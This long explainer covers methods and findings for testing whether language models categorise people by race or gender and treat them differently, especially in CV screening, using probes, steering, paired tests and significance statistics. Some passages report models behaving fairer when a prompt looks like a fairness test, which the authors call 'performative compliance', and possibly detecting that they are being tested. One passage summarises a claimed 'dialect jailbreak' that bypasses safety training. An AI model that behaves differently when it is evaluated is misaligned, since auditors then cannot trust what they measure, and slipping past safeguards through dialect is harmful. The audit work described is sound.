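A company that has no data on race may want to audit its past decisions by having a model guess applicants' groups from their names. If the applicants the model declines to label fared worse than the labelled members of their own group, the audit would understate that group's disadvantage.

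A refusal is also poor evidence that a name has no influence on the model. Pipal and colleagues found that the pattern of Haiku's refusals carried information about race and improved predictions when combined with BISG. How many names Haiku labelled also depended on the request. Adding the voter's county cut the share from 53.8% to 31.1%, and Haiku labelled hardly any names when asked for "ethnic or cultural background" instead of race. A model that refuses to name Mr Diallo's origin may therefore still rank his CV differently because of his name.

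### Reading the group inside a model

When researchers cannot rely on a model's answers, they can train linear probes on its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. If the total predicts a person's race or gender in texts the probe was not trained on, the activations contain information about that trait.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) made this method prominent for chatbots in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They used two language models to write conversations in which an imagined user had a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They ran the conversations through Meta's Llama 2 chat model and trained probes on its activations to predict these attributes. On conversations not used in training, the best probes classified gender correctly 94% of the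 time and age 98% of the time. The researchers concluded that the chatbot had an internal "user model", and they built a dashboard that showed it to users during a chat.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested a simpler explanation by training a classifier on only the words and letter sequences in the same conversations, without any language model. It was right about gender 92% of the time and about age 98% of the time, and the probes did not clearly beat it on either. The task was easy because the conversations were written by models instructed to make the user's attribute show. Garg concludes that such accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user. The same criticism applies to any probe result reported without such a comparison.

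Probes can also miss information that is present. According to *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), a probe's performance depends on the model, the number of texts and the share of texts that contain any demographic evidence. A weak result may just mean that the test was too small.

A probe's accuracy also depends on the kind of text it was trained on. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on prompts that stated the user's attribute outright. On a scale from 0 to 1, these probes scored at least 0.98 on similar prompts but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. For the conversations, the researchers compared the probes' predictions with the model's own multiple-choice answers about the user, whether or not those answers were true. This is a sensible standard for implicit categorisation, because a wrong guess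 about someone's origin can harm them as much as a correct one. The low scores suggest that a model represents a user's gender somewhat differently when the user states it than when the model infers it. Neplenbroek and colleagues also trained their probes on explicit introductions, so those probes may have missed some of the model's inferences.

Asking a model directly does not reliably reveal how it has sorted a user. In tests by Neplenbroek and colleagues, simulated users mentioned only stereotyped interests and then asked "What is my race?" or a similar question. The models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. But when a user with stereotypically Asian interests asked Llama for a story about a festival "from my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

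### Changing the group inside a model

A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To find out, researchers alter the information and leave the prompt alone. As Fuentes and Mueller did for expertise, they find a direction in the activations, such as the average for women minus the average for men, and add this vector, *v*, to the activations *h* while the model produces its answer:

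$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number α sets the strength of the change. If the change affects the answer much more than a random vector of the same length does, the output depends on something the direction represents.

Chen and colleagues tried this with 30 questions for each attribute. They generated pairs of answers with the internal setting pushed in opposite directions, such as towards male and towards female, and asked GPT-4 to match each answer to its setting. It succeeded for 93% of the gender questions and all the age and education questions. In one case, the chatbot offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but claimed that no direct flights were available after the researchers set the user's status to low. Garg's criticism does not explain these results, because the prompt's wording stayed the same.

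Holmov and colleagues included stronger controls. They trained a compact vector of 128 numbers to carry everything the model needed to reproduce its answers about the user, instead of looking for one attribute at a time. Changing this vector in Llama 3.1 flipped 78% of the answers about the targeted attribute, compared with 21% for the ordinary method and 13% for random changes. However, it also flipped 37% of the answers about other attributes. An intervention meant to change only gender may therefore also change an inferred age or income, and any of these could explain a different output.

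Interventions can also exaggerate what happens in normal use, because researchers choose how strongly to change the internal pattern. Fuentes and Mueller's hiring experiment shows that changing the pattern can affect the decision, but not that applicants' names activate it strongly enough to do so. In one of their three models, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, which makes it harder to say what the pattern represented there.

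*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) distinguishes three properties of the information a model holds about groups. The information is readable if a probe can extract it, faithful if groups that are close together inside the model also resemble each other in reality, and used if changing it changes the output. Robbani asked the open model Mistral-7B to predict how 169 US groups, such as Asian Hindus, would answer survey questions, and compared its activations with real survey data. In the best parts of the model, the distances between groups matched the real differences in opinion fairly well, with correlations of up to 0.63. Yet replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error. The study tested survey prediction rather than hiring, and Mistral-7B is a small model, but the result is a clear case of a model that holds information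 about groups and barely uses it.

Removing a model's information about a user's group is harder than adding it. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to push models towards assigning the user to no group, and mostly failed. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) reports that erasing the internal gender direction made recommendations for men and women differ more, so such edits are an uncertain remedy.

### What counts as categorisation

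Researchers disagree about how much evidence is needed to say that a model categorises people. On one view, an internal pattern that tracks a group and changes the output is enough. A clerk who puts every CV he thinks is from an African applicant at the bottom of the pile has categorised the applicants, even if he never writes the word "African" down. Chen and colleagues and Holmov and colleagues come close to this view, since they treat the user model as something researchers can both read and rewrite.

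The opposing view is that a statistical trace in a model's activations does not show that the model has assigned a person to a group. A probe whose only outputs are "male" and "female" will always give one of them, so the categories may come from the researcher rather than the model. Activations contain traces of many features of a text. A probe might detect the number of letters in a name, for example, but this would not show that the model sorts applicants by the length of their names. Garg's results give this view some support because they show that a high probe score can mean little.

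A system can treat people according to an inferred group without ever deciding which group anyone belongs to. Suppose it deducted ten points multiplied by the probability that an applicant belongs to the group. The person in the opening example would lose 1.5 points without the name and 6.8 with it. Defenders of this view can also argue that a probability of 68% doesn't assign anyone to a group, but this argument is weaker because the deduction doesn't depend on such an assignment.

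The two sides would probably judge the possible findings as follows.

| Finding | "A category in all but name" | "Only a statistical trace" |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts the group accurately | Not enough, because the output may not depend on it | Not enough, because the wording may explain it |
| Changing the internal pattern changes the output | Enough, if random changes do much less | Not enough, because the change may affect other attributes |
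| Names, schools and dialect all feed one pattern, and ordinary differences in it change the output | Enough | Strong evidence of a category |
| The model writes down a guess about the group and its decision follows the guess | Enough | Enough |
| Changing the pattern has no effect on the output | Evidence against categorisation in that task | Evidence against categorisation in that task |

The finding about several cues gives the most useful standard for implicit categorisation. A model that reacts to one name may be responding to something else about that name, such as its rarity. The inferred group is a much better explanation if very different cues for that group have the same effect through the same internal pattern. None of the experiments above shows all of this for a hiring system. The dispute also doesn't settle what "categorisation" means in the EU AI Act, which has its own definition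 for biometric systems.

The logistics company cannot look inside a commercial model whose developer keeps the weights private, but it can change several cues separately. If Mr Diallo's name, a school in Dakar and a West African cultural association each lower a CV's rank, that would point towards his inferred origin rather than the name itself. Testing cues together could provide further evidence, because if the ranking follows the inferred group, a second cue should often matter less once a strong first one is present. In the worked example, the association raises the probability of group membership by 32 percentage points on its own but by only 23 when the name is also present.

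## How to test whether outputs differ by group

A paired test gives a model two inputs that are identical except for one cue and compares the outputs. Social scientists used the method on employers long before language models existed, by sending matched applications under different names and counting the replies. Testing a model is much cheaper, because a company can put the same CV through its assistant thousands of times. The result depends on several choices, which the company should make before it sees any data.

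### Building the pairs

The company first has to define the decision it wants to test. The assistant produces a ranking, but applicants care about getting an interview. If the recruiter reads only the top 40 of 200 CVs, the test can count those 40 as shortlisted. The company should set this cut-off before seeing the rankings, because someone who tries 20, 40 and 60 afterwards can pick whichever gives the answer they hoped for. The company should also test the assistant rather than the underlying model, because the software firm's standing instructions are part of every prompt.

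The next choice is which groups to compare and which cues to use. Here the company suspects that applicants of West African origin do worse than applicants of German origin, so name A in each pair is German and name B is West African. It needs many names for each group, because the result for "Mamadou Diallo" might be due to something peculiar to that name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) drew names at random from lists of distinctively Black and white names. It built four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real job postings, or 24,024 pairs, and kept education, employment history, age and gender the same within each pair.

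Everything except the cue has to stay the same, including the competing applicants and the order of the CVs in the prompt. The name also has to change wherever it appears, for example in the email address and the file name. If a model writes the test CVs, it should do so without being given the names. Otherwise the CVs may differ in more than the name, as ChatGPT's did in the study by Guilbeault and colleagues. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) avoids this by having AI agents first write a candidate without any identity and then add the cues.

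Suppose the logistics company takes 1,000 anonymised CVs from earlier accounting vacancies. It enters each one against the same 199 competitors, once under name A and once under name B.

The assistant may also rank the same CV differently on two identical runs. The company can measure this by running every CV twice under the same name. If 80 of the 1,000 CVs move on or off the shortlist, some of the changes after swapping names will be random too. Random changes should go in both directions about equally often, so they don't create a consistent preference for one name, but they can obscure a real one. Running each version several times and averaging the results reduces the problem.

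Running 200 CVs five times each gives less evidence than running 1,000 CVs once each, because repeated runs of one CV are evidence about only that CV. According to *Instability Floors* (2026), a paper on fairness audits of medical AI agents, the standard paired significance test is valid with one run per version if the cases are independent. Repeated runs make a test more sensitive and show whether its result is consistent. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* requires repeated trials before anyone outside relies on its results, including for legal purposes.

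### Reading the result

The company gets the following result.

| | Shortlisted under name B | Not shortlisted under name B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted under name A | 140 | 100 | 240 |
| Not shortlisted under name A | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The selection rate, the share of CVs that make the shortlist, is 24% under name A and 18% under name B. The difference is 6 percentage points, and the ratio is 18/24, or 0.75. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) uses the difference for interview recommendations. Both are worth reporting because a drop from 24% to 18% means a quarter fewer CVs are shortlisted, whereas a drop from 90% to 84% means only a fifteenth fewer are.

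The ratio can be compared with a benchmark from the EEOC (2024), the US agency that enforces discrimination law at work. The agency generally regards a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". Four-fifths of 24% is 19.2%, so name B needed 192 places on the shortlist to meet the benchmark and got 180. The benchmark is a rule of thumb, not a legal definition of discrimination, and the agency has proposed withdrawing the guidelines that contain it, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

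The four-fifths ratio also has a statistical weakness, which is that it measures the size of a gap but ignores how easily chance could have produced it. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) illustrates this with two firms. One hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and the other hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. The ratio is 0.67 for both, but if the second firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would have indicated discrimination against men. The ratio also depends on which outcome one counts. In the CV test, the rejection rates of 76% and 82% give a ratio of 0.93, which looks harmless.

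To judge the role of chance, the company can use McNemar's test. The 140 CVs that made the shortlist under both names and the 720 that made it under neither don't reveal which name the assistant prefers. That leaves the 100 CVs that succeeded only under name A and the 40 that succeeded only under name B. Statisticians call these the discordant pairs, and there happen to be 140 of them as well. If the name made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either name, like the toss of a coin, and we would expect about 70 each way. The test compares the two counts, *b* and *c*:

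$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(100-40)^2}{140} \approx 25.7$$

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 in only 5% of tests, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a value of 25.7 or more about four times in ten million. A 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 3.7 to 8.3 points, so the company can be confident that there is a gap but less sure of its size.

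The formula is an approximation that works badly for small counts. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses McNemar's test to compare detectors of AI-written text, but switches to exact coin-toss probabilities when there are fewer than 25 discordant pairs.

### Why pairing helps, and how many pairs to use

Suppose the company had instead put name A on 1,000 CVs and name B on 1,000 different ones, and had again found 240 and 180 on the shortlist. The usual test for two separate samples gives a value of about 10.9 instead of 25.7. The value is lower, even though the gap is the same, because one batch might simply have contained better accountants. A paired test rules this out by comparing the results for the same CV under both names. The unpaired test would need nearly 2,400 CVs under each name to give equally strong evidence.

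*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), a study of how models reason about legal cases, used McNemar's test because every model had judged the same 30 cases. This made a paired comparison more powerful than one that treated the models' results as separate samples, but 30 cases were still too few to establish most of the differences between models.

The sensitivity of a paired test depends on the number of discordant pairs. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents stay within their authority, explains this for its own 45 scenarios. With only five discordant pairs, no result can be significant at the 5% level, because five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way 6.25% of the time. If the logistics company had tested 100 CVs and found the same proportions, it would have had 14 discordant pairs, ten for name A and four for name B. The ratio would still be 0.75, but chance would produce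 a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time.

The company can estimate in advance how many pairs it needs. If *d* is the share of pairs it expects to be discordant and *g* is the smallest gap it wants to detect, the number of pairs that gives an 80% chance of a significant result is roughly:

$$N \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d - g^2}\right)^2}{g^2}$$

If 14% of pairs are discordant (*d* = 0.14), detecting a 6-point gap takes about 300 pairs, and a 2-point gap about 2,700. A pilot with about 100 pairs would give the company a rough value for *d*, but finding no gap in the pilot would be very weak evidence that the assistant is fair.

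### Checking real cases

A paired test can only detect the effects of the cues it varies, so the company should also rank real, unaltered applications and compare selection rates between groups. This could reveal that the assistant marks down career gaps or foreign degrees, which swapping names would not show. But real applicants differ in their qualifications, so a gap in selection rates doesn't prove that the assistant treats equally qualified people differently. The company also has to know each applicant's group, and guessing it from names introduces the errors that Pipal and colleagues found.

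Raghavan and Kim distinguish testing a tool during development from judging it afterwards. Courts judge whether a practice disadvantaged a group, often with little evidence beyond selection rates. Developers have more information and can run experiments, including paired tests. Raghavan and Kim therefore object to developers making equal selection rates their main target, partly because firms can game it.

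Real data are often scarce. If only 12 people of West African origin apply in a year, one more place on the shortlist changes their selection rate by more than 8 percentage points. The EEOC guidelines suggest then looking at a longer period, or at the results of the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere. The software firm's other customers could supply such results if they use the assistant in the same way.

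### Other kinds of test

Word-association tests, such as the one by Bai and colleagues, are quick to run and need no CVs. But the hiring results of Fuentes and Mueller suggest that a model can have an association that does not affect its decisions.

Question benchmarks test something somewhat closer to a decision. ImplicitBBQ (Vedula et al., 2026) adapts an older benchmark, BBQ. A BBQ question might describe an old man and a younger one, then ask which of them has trouble remembering things. The "ambiguous" stories give no evidence either way, so the correct answer is "unknown". ImplicitBBQ calls the two people Person A and Person B and replaces the group labels with cues, such as wrinkles and smooth skin.

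To find cues that people associate with a group, the researchers collected 140 candidates from a database of everyday associations and asked 110 people from 25 countries which group each one suggested. They kept the 60 on which people largely agreed. No cue for race met this standard, not even blue eyes for white people, so the benchmark covers age, gender, region, religion, caste and socioeconomic status but not race.

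For ambiguous stories, the bias score combines how often a model guesses with how often its guesses fit the stereotype. If *u* is the share of "unknown" answers, *n* the number of other answers and *n*ₛ the number of those that fit the stereotype, the score is:

$$S = (1-u)\left(\frac{2n_s}{n} - 1\right)$$

Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 40 of 100 questions, and 45 of its 60 guesses fit the stereotype. Its score is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30. A model that always answers "unknown" scores 0, and so does one that always guesses but fits the stereotype only half the time.

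Eight open models correctly answered "unknown" 87% of the time on average when the story named the groups, but only 27% when it used cues. Their mean bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and was highest for caste, at 0.60. When the researchers replaced the cues with irrelevant details such as a blue pen, the models were right at least 93% of the time, so the new format alone does not explain the drop. The benchmark needs to measure both accuracy and bias because a model can guess far more often without leaning further towards the stereotypes. For example, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 89% to 42%, but its bias score went from 0.12 to 0.09.

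ImplicitBBQ is useful for comparing models and can expose a weakness that explicit questions miss. It is little help with Mr Diallo's case, because it leaves out race and because guessing who forgot a party is a very different task from ranking accountants.

In free-text comparison, researchers compare whole answers. They can count refusals, measure how close each answer is to a reference text, or have a classifier rate its tone. This can detect differences that a shortlist doesn't show, such as colder feedback for one group. But the results depend on the quality of the measuring tool, and a difference in wording may not harm anyone.

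An audit of a deployed system covers the whole product as people use it, including cases where recruiters overrule the ranking. Outside auditors can submit matched applications, and a company can analyse its own records.

| Kind of test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Word association | Which way a model's associations lean | Whether any decision depends on them |
| Question benchmark | Whether a model guesses from stereotypes when it has no evidence | How a particular product treats the people it assesses |
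| Paired decision test | Whether a cue changes a decision, and by how much | The effect of cues and situations that nobody included |
| Free-text comparison | Differences in tone, detail and refusals | Whether those differences affect what people get |
| Audit of a deployed system | How groups fare under the product and its users together | Often, which part of the process caused a gap |

The best combination for the logistics company is a paired decision test followed by a check of real cases. The other tests would mainly help it decide where to look.

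### When the choice of cue changes the conclusion

Researchers often test one kind of cue, usually names, and then draw a conclusion about race or gender in general. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is justified in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They expanded a set of 501 questions from people seeking advice about symptoms, salaries or the law, for which the right answer did not depend on race or gender, to 14,440. They signalled the user's group with a first name, an earlier conversation, an explicit label such as "Black male" or, for race only, a translation of the question into African American Vernacular English. This produced 14.8 million prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

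For each question, the researchers measured how far a cue moved the answer from the one the model gave without a cue. They also checked whether different cues for the same group moved the same answers in the same way. Three lists of names that barely overlapped had nearly identical effects, with a correlation of about 0.99. The effects of names and explicit labels had a correlation of 0.84, while those of dialect and the other cues had a correlation of only 0.49. Black and white versions of the same cue had more similar effects (0.98) than different cues for the same group did (0.66 on average). The kind of cue therefore influenced the pattern of answers more than the group did.

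The direction of the bias also varied with the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least one cue favoured Black users while another favoured white users, with non-overlapping confidence intervals. The same was true of gender. An audit that used a single cue would have given a different direction for the gap than the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

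These percentages need care because nobody knows the "true" gap, so the result that most cues agree on may be wrong. With about a million prompts for some combinations of cue and topic, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, and most of the gaps for names and earlier conversations were close to zero. The dialect comparison is between African American English and standard English, which people of every race use. Still, the study makes it hard to defend a general claim about race based on names alone.

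This is partly because some cues barely signal the group. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 for the user's race, it identified Black users 99.3% of the time from a label, 8.6% to 35.6% from a name, depending on the list, and less than 2% from an earlier conversation. Cues also differ in other ways, such as the complexity of the text, which was associated with different answers in all nine combinations. OLMo never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of any model. It may have reacted to the grammar itself, which can harm Black users even without implicit categorisation.

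Haq and Saldías (2026) tested dialect separately from declared identity in *Dialect vs Demographics*. They asked two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to respond in one sentence to each of the openings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. In three versions of the request, the user said he was a sales executive and a white, Black or Singaporean man. The other three had no self-description and were written in standard English, African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The study collected over 24,000 responses.

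Qwen never refused. Gemma evaded the request 630 times, more than a quarter of the time, when the user said he was Black, but only 116 times when the request was written in African American English. Haq and Saldías estimate that saying "Black" instead of "white" raised the probability of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points. They conclude that safety training reacts to explicit labels and that users can bypass it by writing in dialect, which they call a "dialect jailbreak".

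The comparison between "Black" and "white" is convincing for Gemma because the two requests differ by one word. The conclusion about dialect is weaker because Gemma evaded the plain standard English request only 95 times, fewer than for African American English. The difference may therefore come from leaving out the self-description rather than from using dialect. Most of the evasions also don't look like they came from a safety filter. Only 38 of 1,743 were outright refusals, and the rest included replies asking for the full prompt, which a model might well send when it receives half a sentence.

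The direction of the difference in tone depended on whether the cue was a declared identity or dialect. Answers to declared Black and Singaporean users were slightly less negative than answers to a declared white user. Answers to prompts in either group's dialect were slightly more negative than answers to prompts in standard English. These differences were between 0.005 and 0.016 in the probability that a classifier assigned to "negative", so few users would notice them.

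Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several realistic cues and reporting each cue's result and the range instead of a single average. A company that tests only names should limit its conclusion to names.

### Other ways a test can mislead

A name can suggest age and social class as well as ethnicity and gender. In Germany, many people associate the name Kevin with a lower social class, and other names with a particular generation. Vedula and colleagues add that these associations can vary by place. Jean is a woman's name in English and a man's in French, and Sameer suggests a Hindu in some communities and a Muslim in others. The company should ask people what they associate with its test names, and choose names for both groups that suggest similar ages and backgrounds. It could also compare two German names that imply different social classes. If Kevin Weber drops nearly as far as Mamadou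 Diallo, class may account for much of the gap.

Another weakness is that test conditions can differ from real use. The African American English request in Haq and Saldías's study contains the phrase "hit with a me a quick lil' one-sentence response", which looks like a mistake rather than dialect. They warn that their results concern reactions to artificial markers of dialect, not to real speakers. Tonneau and colleagues restricted answers to "yes", "no" or a number. This makes the answers easy to compare but removes the explanations a real user would read. They also point out that GPT-5.2 may behave differently through OpenAI's interface for programmers than in a finished product, which can add its own instructions and filters.

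A model may also detect that it is being tested. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* took its names from published experiments, including a famous one from 2004 that is probably in models' training data. Two identical CVs in the same prompt would make the test even more obvious. If the model then responds more carefully, the test will understate the bias in ordinary use. The company can reduce this risk by using unfamiliar names, sending only one version of a CV at a time and making the test applications as messy as real ones.

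Averages can hide gaps in opposite directions. Suppose half of 1,000 pairs concern accounting jobs, where 50 CVs succeed only under name A and 20 only under name B, and half concern warehouse jobs, where the numbers are reversed. Each gap is significant on its own, with a McNemar value of about 12.9, but the combined counts are 70 and 70, which give a value of zero. In simulations of up to 300 cases, *Instability Floors* found that McNemar's test hardly ever detected an effect whose direction alternated between cases. Counting all changes, whatever their direction, can help. If swapping names changes far more results than rerunning the same name does, the name affects some results, and the company can look at each type of job separately.

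Testing many subgroups makes false alarms more likely. If a company makes 20 independent comparisons and none involves a real difference, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level is 64%. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* and Vedula et al. both use a common remedy, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results reported as significant. The researcher sorts the *m* p-values (the probabilities of results at least as extreme if there were no real difference) from smallest to largest and compares the *k*-th with 0.05 × *k*/*m*. The researcher then finds the last p-value that is no larger than its threshold and counts that result and all those before it as significant.

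With five comparisons, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, the first three results are still significant after the correction. The fourth is not, though it would have been on its own. The correction only works if it includes every comparison, so the company should list its comparisons in advance and keep the results that show no gap.

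## What the tests have found, and what reduces the differences

### Two results from 2024

In a study published in *Nature* in 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed language models short texts in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and texts with the same meaning in standard American English. They then asked the models to judge the writers. None of the texts mentioned race. The models matched dialect speakers with less prestigious jobs. Given only a short text from each invented criminal defendant, they convicted 68.7% of those who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When asked directly about Black people, however, the newer models of the time gave mostly favourable descriptions.

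In the same year, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested CV retrieval, in which software searches for the CVs that best match a job. They used three embedding models, which turn a whole document into one vector, and ranked CVs by how close their vectors were to the job description's vector. They then changed the names on the CVs. White-associated names came out ahead in 85% of comparisons and women's names in only 11%, according to University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024). Black men were the most disadvantaged, according to Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*. These percentages measure how often a group came out ahead, not by how much, so a slight but consistent preference can look large.

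Neither result carries over directly to a current chatbot that ranks CVs. Training a chatbot to give fair answers does not affect retrieval by vector distance, because that retrieval produces no written answer. The dialect result may also be partly due to grammar, since Tonneau and colleagues later found large dialect gaps in a model that never recognised the speakers as Black. Chatbots often favour Black applicants in tests where only the name changes. But Hofmann and colleagues found that models can give good answers about a named group while treating people who merely seem to belong to it worse, and newer models have shown the same contrast.

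### Hidden cues in newer models

Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, tested this contrast with 100 everyday moral dilemmas, each with two options, one of which is better for a person in the story. They first recorded a model's choice when the dilemma included no demographic details. They then gave the model the person's gender and race, either with a label such as "woman, Hispanic" or through a logic puzzle with clues like "A and B have the same gender". The puzzle has only one solution, so they could check whether the model had correctly worked out the person's gender and race.

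The researchers tested 14 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and left one out of the main results because it rarely gave a usable answer. When the person's identity was given through a puzzle instead of a label, the models switched against the person more often, by 4.4 percentage points on average, and switched in the person's favour only 0.9 points more often. The shift remained when the researchers counted only puzzles that the model had solved. For women, 11 of the 13 models became less favourable. Three models, including GPT-4o, became more favourable overall.

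The researchers call this "performative compliance", because the models seem to behave fairly when a prompt looks like a fairness test. Another possible explanation is that the puzzle itself makes the models harsher, since they became less favourable to every group, including men and white people. The researchers reply that a general effect of the puzzle would have increased favourable and unfavourable changes alike, but a puzzle could also push answers in one direction. The experiment is therefore good evidence that results from labelled prompts don't predict results from hidden cues, but weaker evidence that hidden cues cause discrimination between groups.

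Names are a more ordinary hidden cue. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) collected 300,000 answers to fill-in-the-blank questions. They gave a model a sentence such as "_ is going to a 20th high school reunion" and two first names, and asked which name fitted best. The abstract mentions six models, but the results cover five, all small and some years old. All five tended to choose women's names. Women's names were chosen more often for the sentence about a recent fight with a spouse than for the average sentence.

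Race mattered much less. Whiter-sounding names had a small advantage in three models and a small disadvantage in two, so the paper's conclusion that all the models lean towards white names is too strong. The order of the names mattered far more than the names themselves, with odds of between 2.5 to one and 22 to one in favour of the name listed first. The researchers randomised the order, as anyone testing a ranking tool should. The task was to choose a name for a sentence about a school reunion, which harms nobody, and the researchers acknowledge that it is contrived.

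### A near-zero average with gaps inside it

The fullest recent test of hiring is *Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 16 November 2026. It examines two steps that many job applications now go through, in which one model writes the CV and another judges it. Bocconi University in Milan publicised the paper two days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026).

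*Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a study of 98 occupations in the US labour market and six models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. The models wrote 35,280 CVs, 60 for each combination of model and occupation, from prompts that differed in the applicant's gender. The models then scored the applicants and recommended salaries.

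The women's CVs put more emphasis on friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra tasks, which rarely lead to promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a classifier trained on the remaining text still identified the intended gender 81% of the time. Models wrote these CVs from scratch, and a real person's CV, with real employers and dates, could reveal more or less about gender.

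Averaged over all occupations, men and women received almost the same scores. But women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where they hold less than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80%. Part of the gap came from the wording of the CVs, and part came from the judging, because the models scored the same document differently when the researchers changed only the stated gender.

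A shortlist can magnify a gap as small as 2.7%. Suppose men's scores average 80 with a standard deviation of 10, and the cut-off admits the top 20% of men. If women's scores have the same spread but a 2.7% lower average, only about 14.5% of women pass. The ratio of the two selection rates is 0.73, below the four-fifths benchmark. In the researchers' own hiring simulation, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screening.

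Salary recommendations favoured men more generally. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models recommended 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. The difference reached about $186 a month in occupations with especially large real pay gaps. When the prompt gave a first name instead, five of the six models still recommended less for women in those occupations, but GPT 5.4 recommended more.

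In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, says the models mirror the labour market, penalising women in occupations where women are a minority and men where men are. He thinks this explains why earlier studies contradicted each other, since a test's average depends on which occupations it includes. It probably explains some of the disagreement, and other studies have found the same pattern. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) had a model score more than 14,000 artificial Mexican CVs, changing only the name and stated gender. Women's CVs for truck-driving jobs scored higher when presented as men's, and men's CVs for nursing jobs scored higher when presented as women's.

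The near-zero average may also be recent. *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, a 2024 project summary by Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, reported that the leading models of the time discriminated against women when screening CVs, particularly in male-dominated occupations. The Bocconi team's 2024 advance registration of its experiments has the same title. Newer models may be more even-handed on average, but a different choice of occupations could also explain the change.

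### Tests that favour women or Black applicants

Many experiments have found advantages for the groups that discrimination law was mainly written to protect. David Rozado's *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* asked 22 models to choose between two CVs for the same job, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's. Each pair appeared twice with the names swapped, so a stronger CV couldn't explain a preference for one gender. All 22 models chose women more often, and this held across 70 professions. Adding a field that stated the applicant's gender increased the preference.

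Jiafu An and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs (summarised in *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases*, VoxDev, 2025). Women scored higher than men with similar experience, education and skills, but Black men scored lower than comparable applicants. These gaps would change an applicant's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points. An audit that compared only men with women, or only Black with white applicants, could have missed the disadvantage of Black men.

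In 2024, Johann Gaebler and colleagues tested models on applications for teaching jobs. They found moderate differences by race and gender, which changed little when they varied the application documents or the wording of the task. This suggests that changing the prompt does not always overturn a result.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks found larger differences. Their simplest prompts produced little bias, but interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points when they added details a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. These gaps always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The bias was not visible in the models' written reasoning.

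Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations and found advantages for women and Black candidates but a penalty for disabled candidates. They compared these results with earlier experiments in which researchers sent matched applications to human employers. The models reversed the usual direction of racial discrimination, penalised disabled candidates less than the employers did, and gave women nearly three times the advantage. A company that replaced a human screener with a model might therefore reduce discrimination against one group and introduce it against another.

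These results deserve as much weight as those showing disadvantages for women. They also show discrimination in the legal sense, because the law protects men and white applicants too.

### Why the direction changes

The choice of model can matter more than anything else. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) asked several open models to choose between an equally qualified man and woman to interview for each of 332,044 real job advertisements. Women's share of callbacks ranged from 1.4% for Ministral to 87.3% for Gemma. Most models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. The range probably exaggerates the differences between models, because a forced choice between equal candidates magnifies a slight preference, as in the word association test.

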